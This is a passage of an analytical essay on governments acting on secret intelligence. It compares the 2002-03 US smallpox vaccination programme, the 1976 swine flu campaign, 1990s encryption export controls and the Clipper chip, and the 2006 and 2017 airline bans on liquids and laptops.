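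In November 2002 a CIA paper stated that Iraq "probably" retained strains of the smallpox virus. This sounds stronger than the earlier estimate of an even chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme, although the commission found that the agencies were still relying on the same sources. Both statements can be true, since a country may keep a virus without making it part of a weapons programme. Still, someone who heard only the CIA paper's statement would have thought that the case had become stronger.

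The Senate's intelligence committee reviewed the October estimate in 2004 and found that major judgements about Iraq's weapons were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying intelligence (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). According to the Institute of Medicine, the Senate review and the postwar search both showed that much of the evidence was weak, including the evidence on smallpox. The committee also criticised the public version of the estimate for turning cautious conclusions into statements of fact, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. For example, the secret text begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the public text, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued".

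The US-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country after the invasion and published its findings on smallpox in *Biological Warfare*, a volume of its 2004 report. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept stocks of the virus or was working on it as a weapon. It did find that Iraq had intended to develop smallpox before 1991. A senior weapons official said the chief virus researcher had started with camelpox because it was easier to handle, and was supposed to move on to smallpox later.

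Even with Iraq under occupation, the Survey Group concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the claim that old smallpox samples had survived there. Iraq's health ministry had attested in 1978 that it had destroyed all of them, but nobody independent had checked. A former adviser to the health minister was "90% certain" that Saddam had not destroyed the last ones, and a biologist with indirect access to the information said that Iraq had acquired the virus from Russia in 1992. The Survey Group interviewed close to a dozen Iraqi virologists, but none could confirm that any samples existed. Looters had reportedly emptied the culture collection at one laboratory that might have held them. Nobody has shown that the intelligence was false, but an estimate of 50 percent is hard to refute anyway because it fits either outcome. The agencies can more fairly be criticized for giving such a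 high figure with too little good evidence.

### The attack probability that would justify vaccination

*A Model for a Smallpox-Vaccination Policy* (Bozzette, Boer and colleagues, 2003) estimated how many people would die in five kinds of smallpox release under different vaccination policies. It simulated the spread of the disease with a model that allows for chance, using assumptions drawn from outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the paper on January 30, 2003, seven weeks after Bush's announcement.

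They first worked out how many people would die if nobody had been vaccinated beforehand and officials responded to an outbreak by isolating patients and vaccinating their contacts. Vaccinating health workers in advance would reduce deaths in a large attack, because they would be among the people most affected. But the vaccine would kill 25 people nationally whether or not an attack came. The threshold uses the formula from the previous section with deaths in place of dollars, so it is 25 divided by the number of lives advance vaccination would save.

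| Release | Expected deaths without advance vaccination | Probability above which vaccinating health workers in advance saves lives |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or theft at a laboratory | 7 | Never |
| Infected people spreading the virus | 19 | Never |
| Attack on a building | 300 | 22% |
| Low-impact attack on an airport | 2,735 | At least 0.9% |
| High-impact attack on an airport | 54,729 | 0.2% |

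Bozzette and colleagues give the thresholds of 22 and 0.2 percent in their summary, and the other entries in the last column follow from their figures. In the two smallest releases, the vaccine would kill more people than the virus, even if the release were certain. In the low-impact airport attack, advance vaccination could save at most 2,735 people, so the threshold is at least 25 / 2,735, or 0.9 percent.

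Dividing 25 by each threshold gives the number of lives that vaccination would save in that attack under the model: about 114 for the building attack (25 / 0.22) and about 12,500 for the high-impact airport attack. A government that feared several kinds of attack could add up the expected savings. Neither a 12 percent chance of a building attack nor a 0.1 percent chance of a high-impact airport attack would justify the vaccine alone, but if the government faced both risks, vaccination would save about 26 lives on average, just over the 25 needed to justify it.

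The case for vaccinating the general public in advance was much weaker. Vaccinating both health workers and the public would cause 482 deaths. Even if this prevented every death in the high-impact attack, the probability of that attack would have to be almost 0.9 percent to justify vaccination. The real threshold would be higher because no campaign reaches everyone. Bozzette and colleagues favoured vaccinating health workers unless the likelihood of any attack was very low, and vaccinating the public only if a national attack or several attacks were likely.

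The government never published a probability to compare with these numbers. In June 2002 Modlin said that officials had told his committee the risk was "low but not zero", and that the committee obviously could not put a number on it. That phrase could mean 0.01 percent, which would not justify vaccinating anyone in the model, or 2 percent, which would easily justify vaccinating health workers if officials feared the worst attack in the model. If they feared an attack on a building, even 20 percent would be too low to justify vaccinating health workers.

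The terms intelligence analysts ordinarily use for probability are too coarse to help here. The lowest band on ODNI's current scale for analysts, "almost no chance", runs from 1 to 5 percent. That whole band lies above the threshold for the high-impact airport attack, so even if an analyst truthfully reported almost no chance of such an attack, health workers should still get the vaccine.

The October estimate's even chance that Iraq had smallpox would have been more useful. If Iraq was the only likely attacker, a 50 percent chance would bring the high-impact attack up to the threshold as long as there was at least a 1 in 250 chance that Iraq would carry out such an attack if it had the virus. Someone who put the chance that Iraq had the virus at only 5 percent would need the chance of it then attacking to be at least 1 in 25. People can reasonably dispute both figures, but both affect the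 decision.

The model counts only deaths, not illness, money or diverted staff. Its figure of 25 deaths also implies a large campaign, because at one or two deaths per million, vaccinating the 500,000 people in the first phase would be expected to cause one death at most. A small campaign for the people most likely to meet the first patients could have a lower threshold than the table shows, because each dose would do more good. This supports the committee's original figure of 20,000 people better than it supports the 10 million.

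### Orders for soldiers, requests for civilians

The government required some people to take the smallpox vaccine and asked others to volunteer. CDC's *Protecting Americans* (2002) announced volunteer response teams of health workers, but CDC stated that military and civilian defence personnel who might deploy to dangerous areas "will be vaccinated". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Smallpox Vaccine Stockpile and Vaccination Policy*, the government began vaccinating an estimated 500,000 troops and other personnel on the day of the announcement. Civilian vaccinations did not begin until late January.

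PBS NewsHour reported that by August 2003 more than 450,000 military personnel and some 38,000 civilian health workers had received the vaccine. The target for each group was 500,000. By the end of 2004, the civilian total was still below 40,000.

Differences between the two groups limit this comparison. Soldiers on their way to the Persian Gulf had more reason to fear Iraqi weapons than nurses in Ohio did. There was also a practical argument for vaccinating troops early. The vaccine works if given shortly after exposure, but CDC warned that vaccinating troops overseas in an emergency might not be feasible. At home the government could wait, and its *vaccination program statement* (2002) noted that it had enough vaccine for every person in the country.

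Still, the military figure is almost no evidence of whether soldiers found the threat convincing, because they had to obey. The civilian figure is more informative because hospital workers could refuse. They understood the vaccine's risks and had supported limited vaccination in surveys, yet most of those the government hoped to recruit declined. Officials lose this kind of information when a control is mandatory. If the government had been able to order health workers to take the vaccine, it could have reported a success, and nobody would have learned how few accepted its reasons.

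A refusal doesn't prove that the programme was a mistake, because a volunteer takes a personal risk mainly to protect other people. *Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), by researchers at CDC, considers the decision from one person's point of view, assuming a 1-in-10 risk of an attack that causes 1,000 initial cases. In a country of about 290 million people, the average American would have roughly a 1 in 3 million chance of being one of those cases. The chance of dying from the vaccine was one or two in a million. An emergency department worker would face a much higher risk from smallpox than the average American, but could still sensibly refuse a vaccine that was worthwhile for the country as a whole.

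Senior officials' own choices followed the same distinction between orders and requests. DVIDS, the US military's news service, reported that Bush took the vaccine because he would not order troops to take anything he wouldn't take himself. His family and staff did not take it. KFF Health News' *As Expected, Bush Announces Smallpox Vaccination Plan* reported that Thompson also declined the vaccine and thought other cabinet members should decline it too. This was consistent with the official advice, since cabinet members don't treat patients, but it can't have helped recruitment.

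### What the programme cost

By spring 2003 the vaccine seemed more dangerous than the old data had suggested. After several people had fatal heart attacks following vaccination, CDC excluded people with heart conditions. Doctors also found inflammation of the heart in military personnel and probably in civilians. In June the vaccine committee advised CDC not to extend vaccination beyond the first response teams. If the heart complications had doubled the vaccine deaths in Bozzette and colleagues' model, the thresholds would have doubled too, to 44 percent for a building attack and 0.4 percent for the worst airport attack.

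Volunteers also worried about who would pay if the vaccine injured them. The compensation plan became law only in April 2003, as the Institute of Medicine notes, about three months after civilian vaccination began. The government was asking people to take a known risk based on secret evidence, and it could at least have settled compensation first.

The programme may have done the most harm by taking health departments away from other work. In March 2003 the association of county and city health officials surveyed local agencies, and 79 percent reported that smallpox activities had harmed their other preparations for bioterrorism. The programme therefore probably left the country less ready for attacks with other germs. Local departments also delayed childhood immunisations, cancelled family planning clinics and cut services for mothers and children. One county was dealing with a tuberculosis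 outbreak while smallpox work and budget cuts depleted its resources. The government at first provided no money specifically for the programme, but later added $100 million.

These are the side effects that Stern and Wiener accuse security officials of overlooking. The Institute of Medicine found no sign that planners had analysed them sufficiently. It also could not say whether the country was better prepared for smallpox at the end, because nobody had defined or measured preparedness.

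### Why an unexplained reason lost support

In *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, the last chapter of its 2005 book, the Institute of Medicine argues that the programme failed to win support largely because the government never properly explained it. The government did not tell state and local health officials why smallpox was the priority, why vaccination had to start before an attack, or why it planned to vaccinate so many more people than experts had first proposed. Some of the answers may have been classified. But whether to vaccinate 20,000 or 10 million people was also a public health question, and the government could have discussed much of it without revealing an intelligence source.

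The official messages also conflicted. The government said no attack was imminent, yet CDC's first guidance asked states to carry out the vaccinations within 30 days. Health workers who noticed had to guess why. The president of a large hospital system told the Institute's committee of a concern that the government might be hiding something worse, perhaps that somebody had turned the virus into a weapon. Others concluded that the programme was really about the coming war with Iraq. Federal officials sometimes denied this and sometimes seemed to confirm it.

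CDC was the agency health workers normally trusted on such questions, but the Institute thought senior officials had probably restricted what CDC could say. CDC may not have seen the underlying intelligence. If so, the people who had to persuade the hospitals could not check it either.

The Institute's explanation fits the order of events fairly well. Surveys in 2002 showed broad support for vaccinating a limited number of health workers, and newspapers were already reporting a slow start in early February 2003, before the heart complications became a major concern. But there was also no compensation plan yet, and PBS NewsHour reported that many health workers refused because they feared side effects. The vaccination rate fell steeply in April and May, after the heart complications and the end of major combat in Iraq. The new compensation law did not revive it, though the law came at a bad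 time. Nobody can separate these causes precisely. They also worked together, because volunteers who didn't know the benefit of vaccination couldn't weigh it against the known risk.

Publishing the intelligence would not necessarily have improved the decision. If nurses had heard in January 2003 that there was an even chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox, more of them might have volunteered because of a poor estimate. Disclosure would have helped only if the government had also described how thin the evidence was. The Institute similarly blames the government for failing to discuss the uncertainty, and for leaving the official threat assessment unchanged as the war ended and searchers found no smallpox in Iraq. It does not blame the government for relying on intelligence that later proved weak, since public health officials often act on uncertain information.

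### A hospital system that set its own triggers

One university health system found a way to take the threat seriously without accepting the government's word. Its leaders planned for vaccination after an attack, and decided that they would vaccinate staff in advance only if one of three things happened:

1. a case of smallpox occurred anywhere in the world;
2. the federal or state government provided information about a serious smallpox risk;
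3. somebody found stocks of the virus outside the two approved laboratories.

The hospital epidemiologist said they wanted the decision to rest on evidence rather than ideology. The hospitals could expect to hear about the first and third triggers from several sources. The second trigger still relies on the government, but it requires new information instead of a general statement that the risk isn't zero.

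Triggers like these suited smallpox because the vaccine works if given shortly after exposure and the country had plenty of it. The system would lose some protection if the world's first case arrived at its own emergency department, where the staff would be unvaccinated. But it avoided the vaccine's harms throughout the programme because no trigger occurred. A threat that does most of its damage within hours would need different triggers, since the first public sign might come too late.

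The government could also have adopted triggers, including some for stopping. In May 2003 the Institute's committee asked CDC to pause between the first and second phases, check the vaccine's safety and plan for the next group. CDC refused, partly to keep up momentum. Many state and local programmes stopped anyway because they had run out of volunteers.

### Swine flu in 1976

The United States had already vaccinated people against an epidemic that never came. In early 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu virus similar to one found in pigs, and tests showed it had spread to other recruits. Scientists feared a pandemic like that of 1918. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the entire population.

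Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine within about ten weeks. No pandemic followed. In December the government suspended the programme after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later studies estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in total.

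Nobody had to keep the evidence for this threat secret, and no adversary was concealing it. Yet the programme shared many faults with the later one. Officials had no reliable estimate of how likely the feared event was. A dispute over liability for injuries delayed the vaccine until Congress intervened. According to the Institute of Medicine, the government never clarified the assumptions behind the programme and set no points at which to stop and reconsider. Congress's auditors recommended in 1977 that health officials set such points in advance whenever they had to act on very limited data.

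Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reviewed the affair for the government in 1978. They thought that officials had committed themselves to more than they needed to in March. Manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, so the government had to order it then, but it could have put off deciding whether to inject it until the autumn, when everyone would know whether the virus had spread. By then the virus had caused no outbreak beyond Fort Dix. If the government had separated the two decisions, it would have paid for a stockpile that it didn't need, but about 400 people would have been spared a serious illness.

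The argument against this plan was that flu can spread across the country faster than health workers can vaccinate people, and that the vaccine takes time to work. This argument had some force in 1976 but much less in 2002, because smallpox spreads more slowly than flu and its vaccine can protect people who have already been exposed to the virus. By December 2002 the government had its stockpile, and it could have trained vaccination teams and vaccinated a small number of people to staff them, close to the 20,000 that the vaccine committee first recommended vaccinating.

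Both programmes tended to decide too much too early, and secrecy therefore didn't cause that tendency. Openness also doesn't guarantee that people are consenting to something sensible, since more than a thousand times as many people accepted the flu vaccine as accepted the civilian smallpox vaccine. Openness doesn't account for all of that difference, because the government also offered the flu vaccine to everyone, and people were familiar with flu and thought its vaccine was safe.

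More importantly, secrecy made mistakes harder to correct. In 1976, every week without a new swine flu outbreak gave critics public evidence against the vaccination programme. In 2003, outsiders could not interpret the absence of an attack because they didn't know what officials had expected or why. The people with access to the secret intelligence could have updated the assessment for them but did not. Because an enemy might hide its weapons or change its plans, officials had reason to relax more slowly than they would with flu, but they still should have said what would change their minds. In December 2002 the government could have announced, without exposing any source, that it would review the programme if a search of Iraq found no smallpox. By September 2003 the search had found none.

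## Encryption controls and the Clipper chip in the 1990s

During the 1990s dispute over encryption, Congress arranged for a committee of outsiders, most with security clearances, to hear the government's secret case and publish their conclusions. Health workers who doubted the smallpox programme had nobody to read the secret intelligence for them.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main users were armed forces and diplomats, and intelligence agencies learned a great deal by breaking foreign codes. The United States therefore regulated encryption as a munition. Companies could sell any encryption at home but needed an arms licence from the State Department to export it. Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that even people who wanted to offer free encryption software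 on the internet needed a licence.

The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In the mid-1990s, companies could export some software with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but not the widely used Data Encryption Standard (DES), which used 56-bit keys.

Most of the harm that officials feared had not yet happened. The House Armed Services Committee's *U.S. Encryption Policy* (1999), the record of two hearings that July, records Barbara McNamara, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), saying that many of the world's communications were still unencrypted. She accepted that a determined adversary could get strong encryption, but wanted the controls to keep it from most other adversaries.

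### How the Clipper chip would have worked

Encryption also worried the police, because criminals could use it to defeat wiretaps. In February 1993 the FBI sent the White House a briefing on the "threat" and possible solutions (FBI, 1993). In April the White House authorised the Clipper chip, which the NSA had developed for telephones, and it became a federal standard in February 1994, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2005). The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of every chip's key "in escrow". The system had five steps.

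1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government split a copy of the key into two parts and gave them to two agencies, one in the Commerce Department and one in the Treasury. Neither part revealed anything about the key by itself.
2. When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key, and the chips encrypted the conversation with it, using a secret cipher called Skipjack.
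3. The chip also sent a short block of data with its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, which it had locked with its own secret key. The receiving chip checked this block and would not decrypt the call without a valid one.
4. Police with a court order recorded the call and read the serial number, using a key common to all Clipper chips.
5. The police showed their legal authority to the two agencies and received both parts of the chip's key. By combining them, they could unlock the temporary key and then the conversation.

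Clipper was a voluntary standard. But the FBI believed that the government would have to make such encryption compulsory, according to documents that EPIC, a privacy group, obtained under freedom of information law and described in *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*. The government also used its compulsory export controls to promote similar systems. *Influencing Software Usage* reports that, to get export licences, the browser maker Netscape agreed to provide a way to recover encryption keys.

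### "If you knew what we knew"

Opponents of these policies who had not seen the secret evidence often heard "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the National Research Council study that Congress commissioned, called this "a common refrain" and attributed it to defenders of secret policies in general, not to a particular official.

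Several officials argued publicly that some of the evidence for controls had to stay secret. In 1982 Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote that the reasons for protecting information were often more sensitive than the information itself, and that public review of the classified evidence was unworkable. In 1999 McNamara told the House committee that she could not fully describe the harm in an open hearing and offered a classified one. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, said he could explain some of the weaknesses of foreign encryption products in a closed session. Representative Neil Abercrombie argued that the frequent need for classified hearings should itself show the public that the security issues were serious, although officials can also classify the evidence for a weak case.

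Inman's argument has some support. The National Research Council cites the example of Libya, which changed its codes and bought advanced encryption equipment from a Swiss company after American officials revealed that they had read its messages about the 1986 bombing of a Berlin disco. But the Council also points out that "if you knew what we knew" is "essentially a plea for trust", and the people who ask for the evidence are often those who don't trust the government.

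At least one politician who had heard secret evidence was not persuaded of the need for encryption controls. Representative Patrick Kennedy said at the 1999 hearing that he had attended closed briefings and appreciated the size of the NSA's task. But he compared the controls to shutting the barn door after the horse had left, and wanted the government to work with American companies to keep their lead.

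Critics could make much of their case against the controls without classified information. In October 1993 a House subcommittee heard industry witnesses in public and an NSA representative in secret. EFF's *Notes from House Hearing on Cryptography Export Controls* (1993), an account by a civil liberties group that opposed the controls, describes how the software developer Ray Ozzie used a laptop and a modem to download DES from a computer in Germany while the members watched. Stephen Walker, the president of a computer security company, reported that a trade association had found more than 250 encryption packages at least as strong as DES. Some members had apparently heard that foreign versions were weaker, so he encrypted a passage of Mozart with several foreign packages and showed that every decrypted copy sounded the same.

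That demonstration showed that the foreign packages could run DES correctly, but not that they were otherwise secure. McNamara and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, reasonably said in 1999 that some foreign products were badly made or hard to use. The NSA had spent a year testing foreign products in 1996 but had classified the results. When Representative Adam Smith cited a public count of 805 foreign products from 35 countries, at least 167 of them top of the line, McNamara replied that she didn't know whether the numbers were accurate.

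### The committee that heard the secret case

In November 1993 Congress called for a full study of encryption policy by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, and required the NSA to cooperate fully. In a 1994 notice about the study, *Study of National Cryptography Policy*, the Council at first said that every committee member would need a high-level clearance. In the end 13 of the 16 members had clearances.

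The committee members' backgrounds made it hard to dismiss them as hostile to the agencies or controlled by them. The chairman, Kenneth Dam, was a law professor and former deputy secretary of state. Ann Caracristi had retired from the NSA, and Benjamin Civiletti had been attorney general. Martin Hellman had helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ozzie, who had downloaded DES in front of Congress, was also a member. The Defense and Commerce Departments paid for the work, but the committee wrote its own conclusions.

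The report came out in May 1996, with no classified version or annex. After several secret briefings, the 13 cleared members agreed that people could debate encryption policy reasonably using unclassified material. *NRC Report Calls Admin Crypto Policy Into Question* (1996), from CDT, another civil liberties group, summarised this as finding that classified information was "not relevant to the policy debate". This slightly overstates the committee's view. The committee thought that many details relevant to policymakers were necessarily secret but "not central" to the arguments for or against the policy.

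The committee distinguished facts that officials need for a particular decision from facts needed to choose a general policy. For example, it heard about the intelligence activities of various countries. Officials need to know what a country is doing when they decide how to treat it, but judging whether export controls make sense mainly requires knowing that some countries will be friendly and others hostile, which is no secret.

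Secret evidence could show that the United States would lose very valuable intelligence if encryption spread, which is a reason to give *L* a high value in the action threshold. But the share of that loss that export controls could prevent, *r*, depended on whether foreigners could get encryption elsewhere. Outsiders could investigate that and estimate the cost of the controls, *C*. If *r* was small and falling, even alarming evidence about *L* might not justify the controls.

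The committee could not be certain that the agencies had told it everything, but it thought they probably had. Members with long experience of secret work had heard nothing to suggest otherwise, and the agencies had every incentive to make their best case. The agencies had also assured the committee that it had received all the relevant information, so they could not plausibly claim afterwards that it would agree with them if it knew what they knew.

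The committee agreed with officials that encryption would make some investigations and intelligence work harder, and it recommended relaxing export controls gradually rather than ending them. It wanted companies to be able to export products with 56-bit DES easily, which would leave some control over stronger encryption and "buy time" for the agencies to adapt. The committee opposed any ban on encryption within the United States. It also opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems police faced. It expected encryption to spread in the long run whatever the government did, and thought the benefits would outweigh the harm.

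### How the controls ended

By then Clipper had failed. In 1993 the government let five outside experts examine the secret Skipjack cipher, and they found no serious weakness. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system around it. The receiving chip checked the block of data in step 3 with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment he tested. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the police would recover a useless key. Even with faster equipment, this was awkward for a telephone call, though more practical for email. Few people bought Clipper telephones anyway, because customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held.

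The export controls lasted longer. At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules and made licences for 56-bit products easier to get for companies that promised to develop key recovery.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995, after the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that computer source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and that the licensing system unlawfully restricted it in advance. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence on security grounds, with no firm deadline and no review by a court. The panel did not need to decide how dangerous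 encryption was to reach this ruling.

Not every judge took this view. In 1996 another court refused to review a decision that the engineer Philip Karn needed a licence to export a disk of encryption code, although he could freely export a book containing the same code. The appeals court later withdrew the Bernstein opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. A judge dismissed Bernstein's case in 2003, so it never produced a lasting decision on whether such controls were constitutional.

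The White House announced the main relaxation in September 1999, and the Commerce Department issued the rules in January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) found that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, though privacy groups still worried about surveillance. In 2000, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019), the European Union abolished controls on encryption trade between its members, and the United States then further loosened its own rules for exports to EU members and several other countries.

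This relaxation came more than three years after the committee's report, so the cleared reviewers evidently did not bring it about by themselves. Foreign competition, lobbying and the Bernstein case all put pressure on the government, and it's hard to say how much the report contributed.

### What officials predicted and what happened

In July 1999 the House committee was considering the SAFE Act, which would have ended most encryption export controls. Hamre predicted that foreign armed forces would get very strong encryption "almost immediately" and that more American troops would be at risk. McNamara expected the bill to severely hamper the NSA. Freeh said the effect on law enforcement would be devastating and that people would die. Attorney General Janet Reno described police listening to terrorists discuss a bomb without being able to understand them.

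These predictions were never strictly tested, because the SAFE Act did not become law and the new rules kept the technical review and some restrictions. But they also concerned the spread of strong encryption more generally, which did happen. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025) notes that web browsers supported encrypted connections by about 2000. In the 2010s, popular messaging services began to encrypt conversations so that even the companies could not read them.

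The best public evidence on policing is the US courts' annual count of wiretaps. Freeh told the committee that judges had approved 1,329 in 1998. In 2012 they approved 3,395, and police reported four cases in which encryption had stopped them from reading what they intercepted, the first since the courts began counting such cases in 2001. Homicides in New York also kept falling, from 633 in 1998 to fewer than 300 in 2017. Prosecutors had credited the earlier fall partly to wiretaps, though many things affect a murder rate. For more than a decade after the government relaxed its controls, the public figures showed nothing like the devastation Freeh had predicted.

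Later wiretap figures are less favorable to the critics of encryption controls. In 2019 police reported more than 400 wiretaps they could not decipher, out of about 3,200 that judges had approved. The true effect is probably larger, because police have little reason to seek a wiretap on a service they know they cannot read. Law enforcement agencies can therefore argue that their warning about encryption was right but early.

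Critics reply that the police have gained other sources of evidence, such as location records, and can sometimes get into a suspect's device. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* describes how German investigators can intercept messages on the device itself, outside the encrypted channel. Critics also doubt the agencies' figures. The FBI said it could not open nearly 7,800 devices in 2017, but the Washington Post reported in 2018 that the FBI had counted many of them more than once and that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

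Critics mainly worry that somebody else could also use any special access created for the police. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) describes the concern as one about large-scale abuse that would be hard to detect. In 2024 US officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies, and in some cases into their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. Some US security officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging. The breach makes the risk much less speculative than it was in 1993, though it doesn't prove that every escrow system would fail.

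The police can identify particular crimes that they could have solved with a readable message, but the thefts and spying that encryption prevents are harder to count because they leave no case file.

The military and intelligence predictions are harder to assess, because the NSA doesn't publish what it can no longer read. Hamre confirmed in 1999 that Osama bin Laden was already using encryption. Smith took this as evidence that the controls were failing, while McNamara replied that people also speed through school zones, and nobody raises the speed limit in response. The September 11 attacks came 20 months after the new rules, but the official inquiry put much of the blame on agencies' failure to share and act on information they already had. Documents leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA was spending about $250 million a year on a project to get around commercial encryption. The agency had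 clearly adapted, but outsiders cannot tell how much intelligence it lost.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that the controls failed because knowledge of encryption spread through academic publications and open-source software. That conclusion is fair if the controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners permanently. But Hamre and McNamara said in 1999 that the aim was delay, and by that standard the controls probably partly worked. The National Research Council thought they had slowed the spread of encryption products but could not contain knowledge.

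People could at least begin to measure the financial cost of the delay. At the 1993 hearing, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation claimed to have lost more than $70 million in a few months, and a software trade group said that the controls shut its members out of a market worth $6 billion to $9 billion. Both were interested parties, and the trade group's figure was the size of a market, not the value of lost sales. But critics could examine the figures, just as they could download the foreign software and test it. Outsiders with security clearances could also hear the government's side and publicly disagree with its policy.

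The committee had an easier task than a reviewer would have had with smallpox. It had to decide whether the argument for the controls depended on secret facts, which it could do without checking whether every secret fact was true. The smallpox policy did depend on a secret fact, namely whether Iraq had the virus. A policy based on a warning that somebody can break encryption now in use, like the one US officials gave in December 2026, would also depend on a secret fact, namely whether the warning is true.

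## Airline bans on liquids in 2006 and laptops in 2017

In August 2006, governments banned airline passengers from carrying liquids into the cabin, and in March 2017 they banned laptops and other large electronics. Passengers had little notice of either ban, and the justification for each depended on intelligence that officials would not fully describe. Criminal trials later confirmed the 2006 warning, but no court has tested the 2017 one.

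### The plot behind the liquids ban

In June 2006 British investigators secretly opened the luggage of Abdulla Ahmed Ali, a suspect who had just returned from Pakistan, and found items that alarmed them. Police then mounted the largest surveillance operation the country had seen. MI5, the domestic intelligence service, entered a London flat Ali was using, found what looked like a bomb factory, and hid a camera and microphone there. On August 3 these recorded Ali and another man, Tanvir Hussain, making devices out of drink bottles. Officers later watched Ali spend two hours in an internet café looking up flights.

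Police arrested 24 people on the night of August 9. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v* (2011) sets out the prosecution's case that suicide bombers would carry explosives disguised as soft drinks onto transatlantic airliners. Ali had already picked seven flights to the United States and Canada, but the group had not yet bought tickets or assembled the bombs. NBC News reported that a senior British official had wanted to keep watching because an attack was not imminent, and that the Americans had pushed for earlier arrests. The White House denied any disagreement. Arresting the men early was safer for passengers, but it meant prosecutors had no tickets or finished bombs as evidence.

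The next morning, passengers leaving British airports had to put almost everything except wallets and travel documents in the hold. The United States banned liquids and gels from the cabin on all flights, with exceptions for baby formula and prescription medicine. By then the main suspects were in custody, so the ban was a precaution against imitators and any accomplices the police had missed. The police knew a great deal about Ali's group, but they could infer little from this about how many such accomplices or imitators there were.

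Britain allowed hand luggage again within a week. On November 6 it replaced the total ban on liquids with a limit of 100 ml per container, with the containers carried in a small clear bag. The American limit is almost the same, at 3.4 ounces. British Airways cancelled 1,280 flights in August and by November put the cost of the new security measures at £100 million. When Ryanair threatened to sue for compensation, the government replied that it had acted under a 1982 aviation security law and owed the airlines nothing.

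### Three years to a verdict

Some people doubted the plot from the start. Nigel Wylde, a former British Army intelligence officer, called it fiction. They had grounds for suspicion because two months earlier police had raided a house in Forest Gate, east London, on intelligence that proved wrong. The technology site The Register wrote that the bombers' method would almost certainly fail, but called it viable after the details came out at the trial.

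The courts were slow to settle whether the plot targeted aircraft. In September 2008 a jury convicted Ali, Hussain and Assad Sarwar of conspiracy to murder but could not agree on that question. The three had suggested that they planned an explosion at a symbolic place, such as an airport terminal, that would kill few people or nobody. A second jury convicted them in September 2009 of plotting to blow up transatlantic airliners. After two more trials, by the Court of Appeal's count, eight men had been convicted of conspiracy to murder and two of lesser offences. The court dismissed the appeals in 2011.

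A court confirmed only three years later that bombers had meant to carry liquid explosives onto aircraft, the specific claim on which the ban rested. The warning was right in substance, though officials had at first spoken of as many as ten aircraft, a number British officials later called "speculative and exaggerated". The verdicts didn't show that the liquids ban was worthwhile, because surveillance had stopped these men before they reached an airport.

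### The laptop ban

At 3 a.m. on March 21, 2017, the US government gave nine airlines, none of them American, 96 hours to ban electronic devices larger than a smartphone from the cabin on flights to the United States from ten airports. The airports were in Amman, Cairo, Istanbul, Jeddah, Riyadh, Kuwait City, Casablanca, Doha, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Passengers could still put the devices in the hold.

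The Department of Homeland Security's *Q&A* (2017) responded to the question of whether there was a specific or credible threat by saying that officials had "reason to be concerned". It also gave public examples, including a laptop bomb on a Somali airliner in February 2016. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, write that an airport worker handed that laptop to the bomber after he had passed the security checkpoint. The aircraft survived. The incident proved that somebody could build such a bomb, but did not explain why the government was acting a year later or why it chose these airports.

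Reporters supplied some of the missing explanation. An official told CNN that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was trying to hide explosives in laptop batteries. In May the Washington Post reported that President Trump had given Russian officials details of an Islamic State plot involving laptops on aircraft, which an ally had discovered. In June the New York Times reported that Israeli hackers had learned of such bombs by getting into the computers of bomb makers in Syria. The leaks made the threat more believable, but they also showed why officials might fear disclosure, since the bomb makers could learn from them how they had been watched. The leaks concerned two rival groups in different countries, and outsiders could not tell whether two sources had confirmed the same danger or officials were describing two separate ones.

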